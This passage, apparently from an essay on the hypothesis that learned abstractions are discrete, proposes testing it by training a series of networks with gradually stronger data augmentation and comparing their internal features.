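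Even for narrow systems, the reply leaves one prediction in place, that abstractions are discrete. Weaker learners may use different subsets of them, but should not use a continuum. Augmentation suits this test because its strength varies smoothly. One could train a long series of otherwise identical networks, each with slightly more noise or larger crops than the last, and compare their internal features instead of their answers. If the features fell into a few recognisable groups and only their weights changed, that would support the hypothesis. If the features themselves changed smoothly across the series, that would count against the hypothesis on a point its defenders have said they will not excuse.
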